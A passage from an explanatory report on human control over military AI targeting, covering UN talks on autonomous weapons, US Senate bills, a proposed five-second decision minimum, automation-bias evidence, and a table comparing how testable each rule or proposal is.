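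The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to the chair's later remarks in a UN transcript. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a stronger agreement.

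### Proposals in Congress

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

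Senators had introduced several bills by then. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them and finds that nearly all rely on a human as the main safeguard. None fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence the person needs. Most require training but do not describe how it should address automation bias.

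The bills also differ in which machines they cover. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would not restrict semi-autonomous systems or those used for defence, and Responsible Statecraft reports that critics worry such exceptions could make it ineffective. Senator Adam Schiff's bill covers AI that identifies, recommends or prioritises targets, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, and would require the Pentagon to name a commander accountable for attacks with AI-enabled weapons. A bill by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether soldiers lose skills as they use more AI, a problem similar to the deskilling that Bainbridge and Vallor feared.

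Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. The group relies partly on a study of drivers, which it says found that people given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds.

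Working out what nearby cars are doing is a different task from deciding whether a vehicle is military. The group also argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which implies that its own figure of five seconds is too short. It replies that five seconds is a minimum and that operators also need training and a well-designed display. Even as a minimum, five seconds is very short. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name took four times as long. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, although the group puts it at less than ten seconds.

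### Whether a required approval helps

The evidence favors critics of a bare approval requirement when they argue that a person without time or information cannot catch many errors, and that the signature may make everyone else less careful. Lauren Kahn, who has studied automation bias in cadets and the public, agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she gives the example of Navy pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during launches from aircraft carriers because the computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

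The example shows that adding human control can kill people. But engineers understand carrier launches well, pilots repeat them constantly, and failures are obvious at once. None of this is true of deciding whether a man in Gaza belongs to an armed group.

Kahn is more hopeful about training than many critics. Carmakers have little control over how people drive, whereas armed forces can train their people, test them and decide who may use a system. The West Point cadets' low rate of following wrong advice gives this view limited support. Even trained people need time to use their training.

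Others object that waiting gets people killed. A Scud can travel more than four miles in five seconds. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that must wait for approval may be useless, and soldiers who depended on it may die. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy, but points out that nobody can recall a mistaken weapon while the link is jammed.

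Much of this dispute is about different kinds of attack. When a missile salvo is incoming, requiring a person to click to approve the response adds little, so people have to use their judgment beforehand, when they choose the mode, area and rules. Before striking a building that has stood for years, such as the school in Minab, a commander can usually wait for a proper check. The hardest cases are in between, such as a mobile launcher that may fire or drive away within minutes.

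### Which rules a test could show to be failing

A rule is easier to enforce if a test can show that a unit has broken it. Existing rules and proposals vary greatly in how well they allow such a test.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires | What a test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Very little, because it sets no level |
| Political Declaration | Training to reduce automation bias | Whether trained people follow less wrong advice, though it sets no target |
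| UN draft of December 2025 | Prevention of automation bias as much as possible | The same, if a state chooses to measure it |
| Schiff's bill | An accountable commander, and tests with civilians realistically present | Whether the system copes in those tests; naming a commander shows nothing about judgment |
| Slotkin's bill | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators | Whether the machine meets the standard |
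| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Five seconds for a decision | Whether the time was available, not how anyone used it |

The standard in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is the most precise, but it covers the machine's performance rather than that of the people using it. The machine in the thousand-contact radar example would pass easily, although an operator who always followed it would still make 30 avoidable errors. She may even check the machine less because it has passed such a test.

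A rule that tested directly for over-reliance would have to cover the person and machine together. It could require a unit to plant wrong recommendations during exercises, under the workload it expects in war, and limit the share of them that its people may approve. Inspectors could repeat the test after six months of good results to see whether people were checking less.

The Senate committee's defence bill would provide some of the necessary data. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
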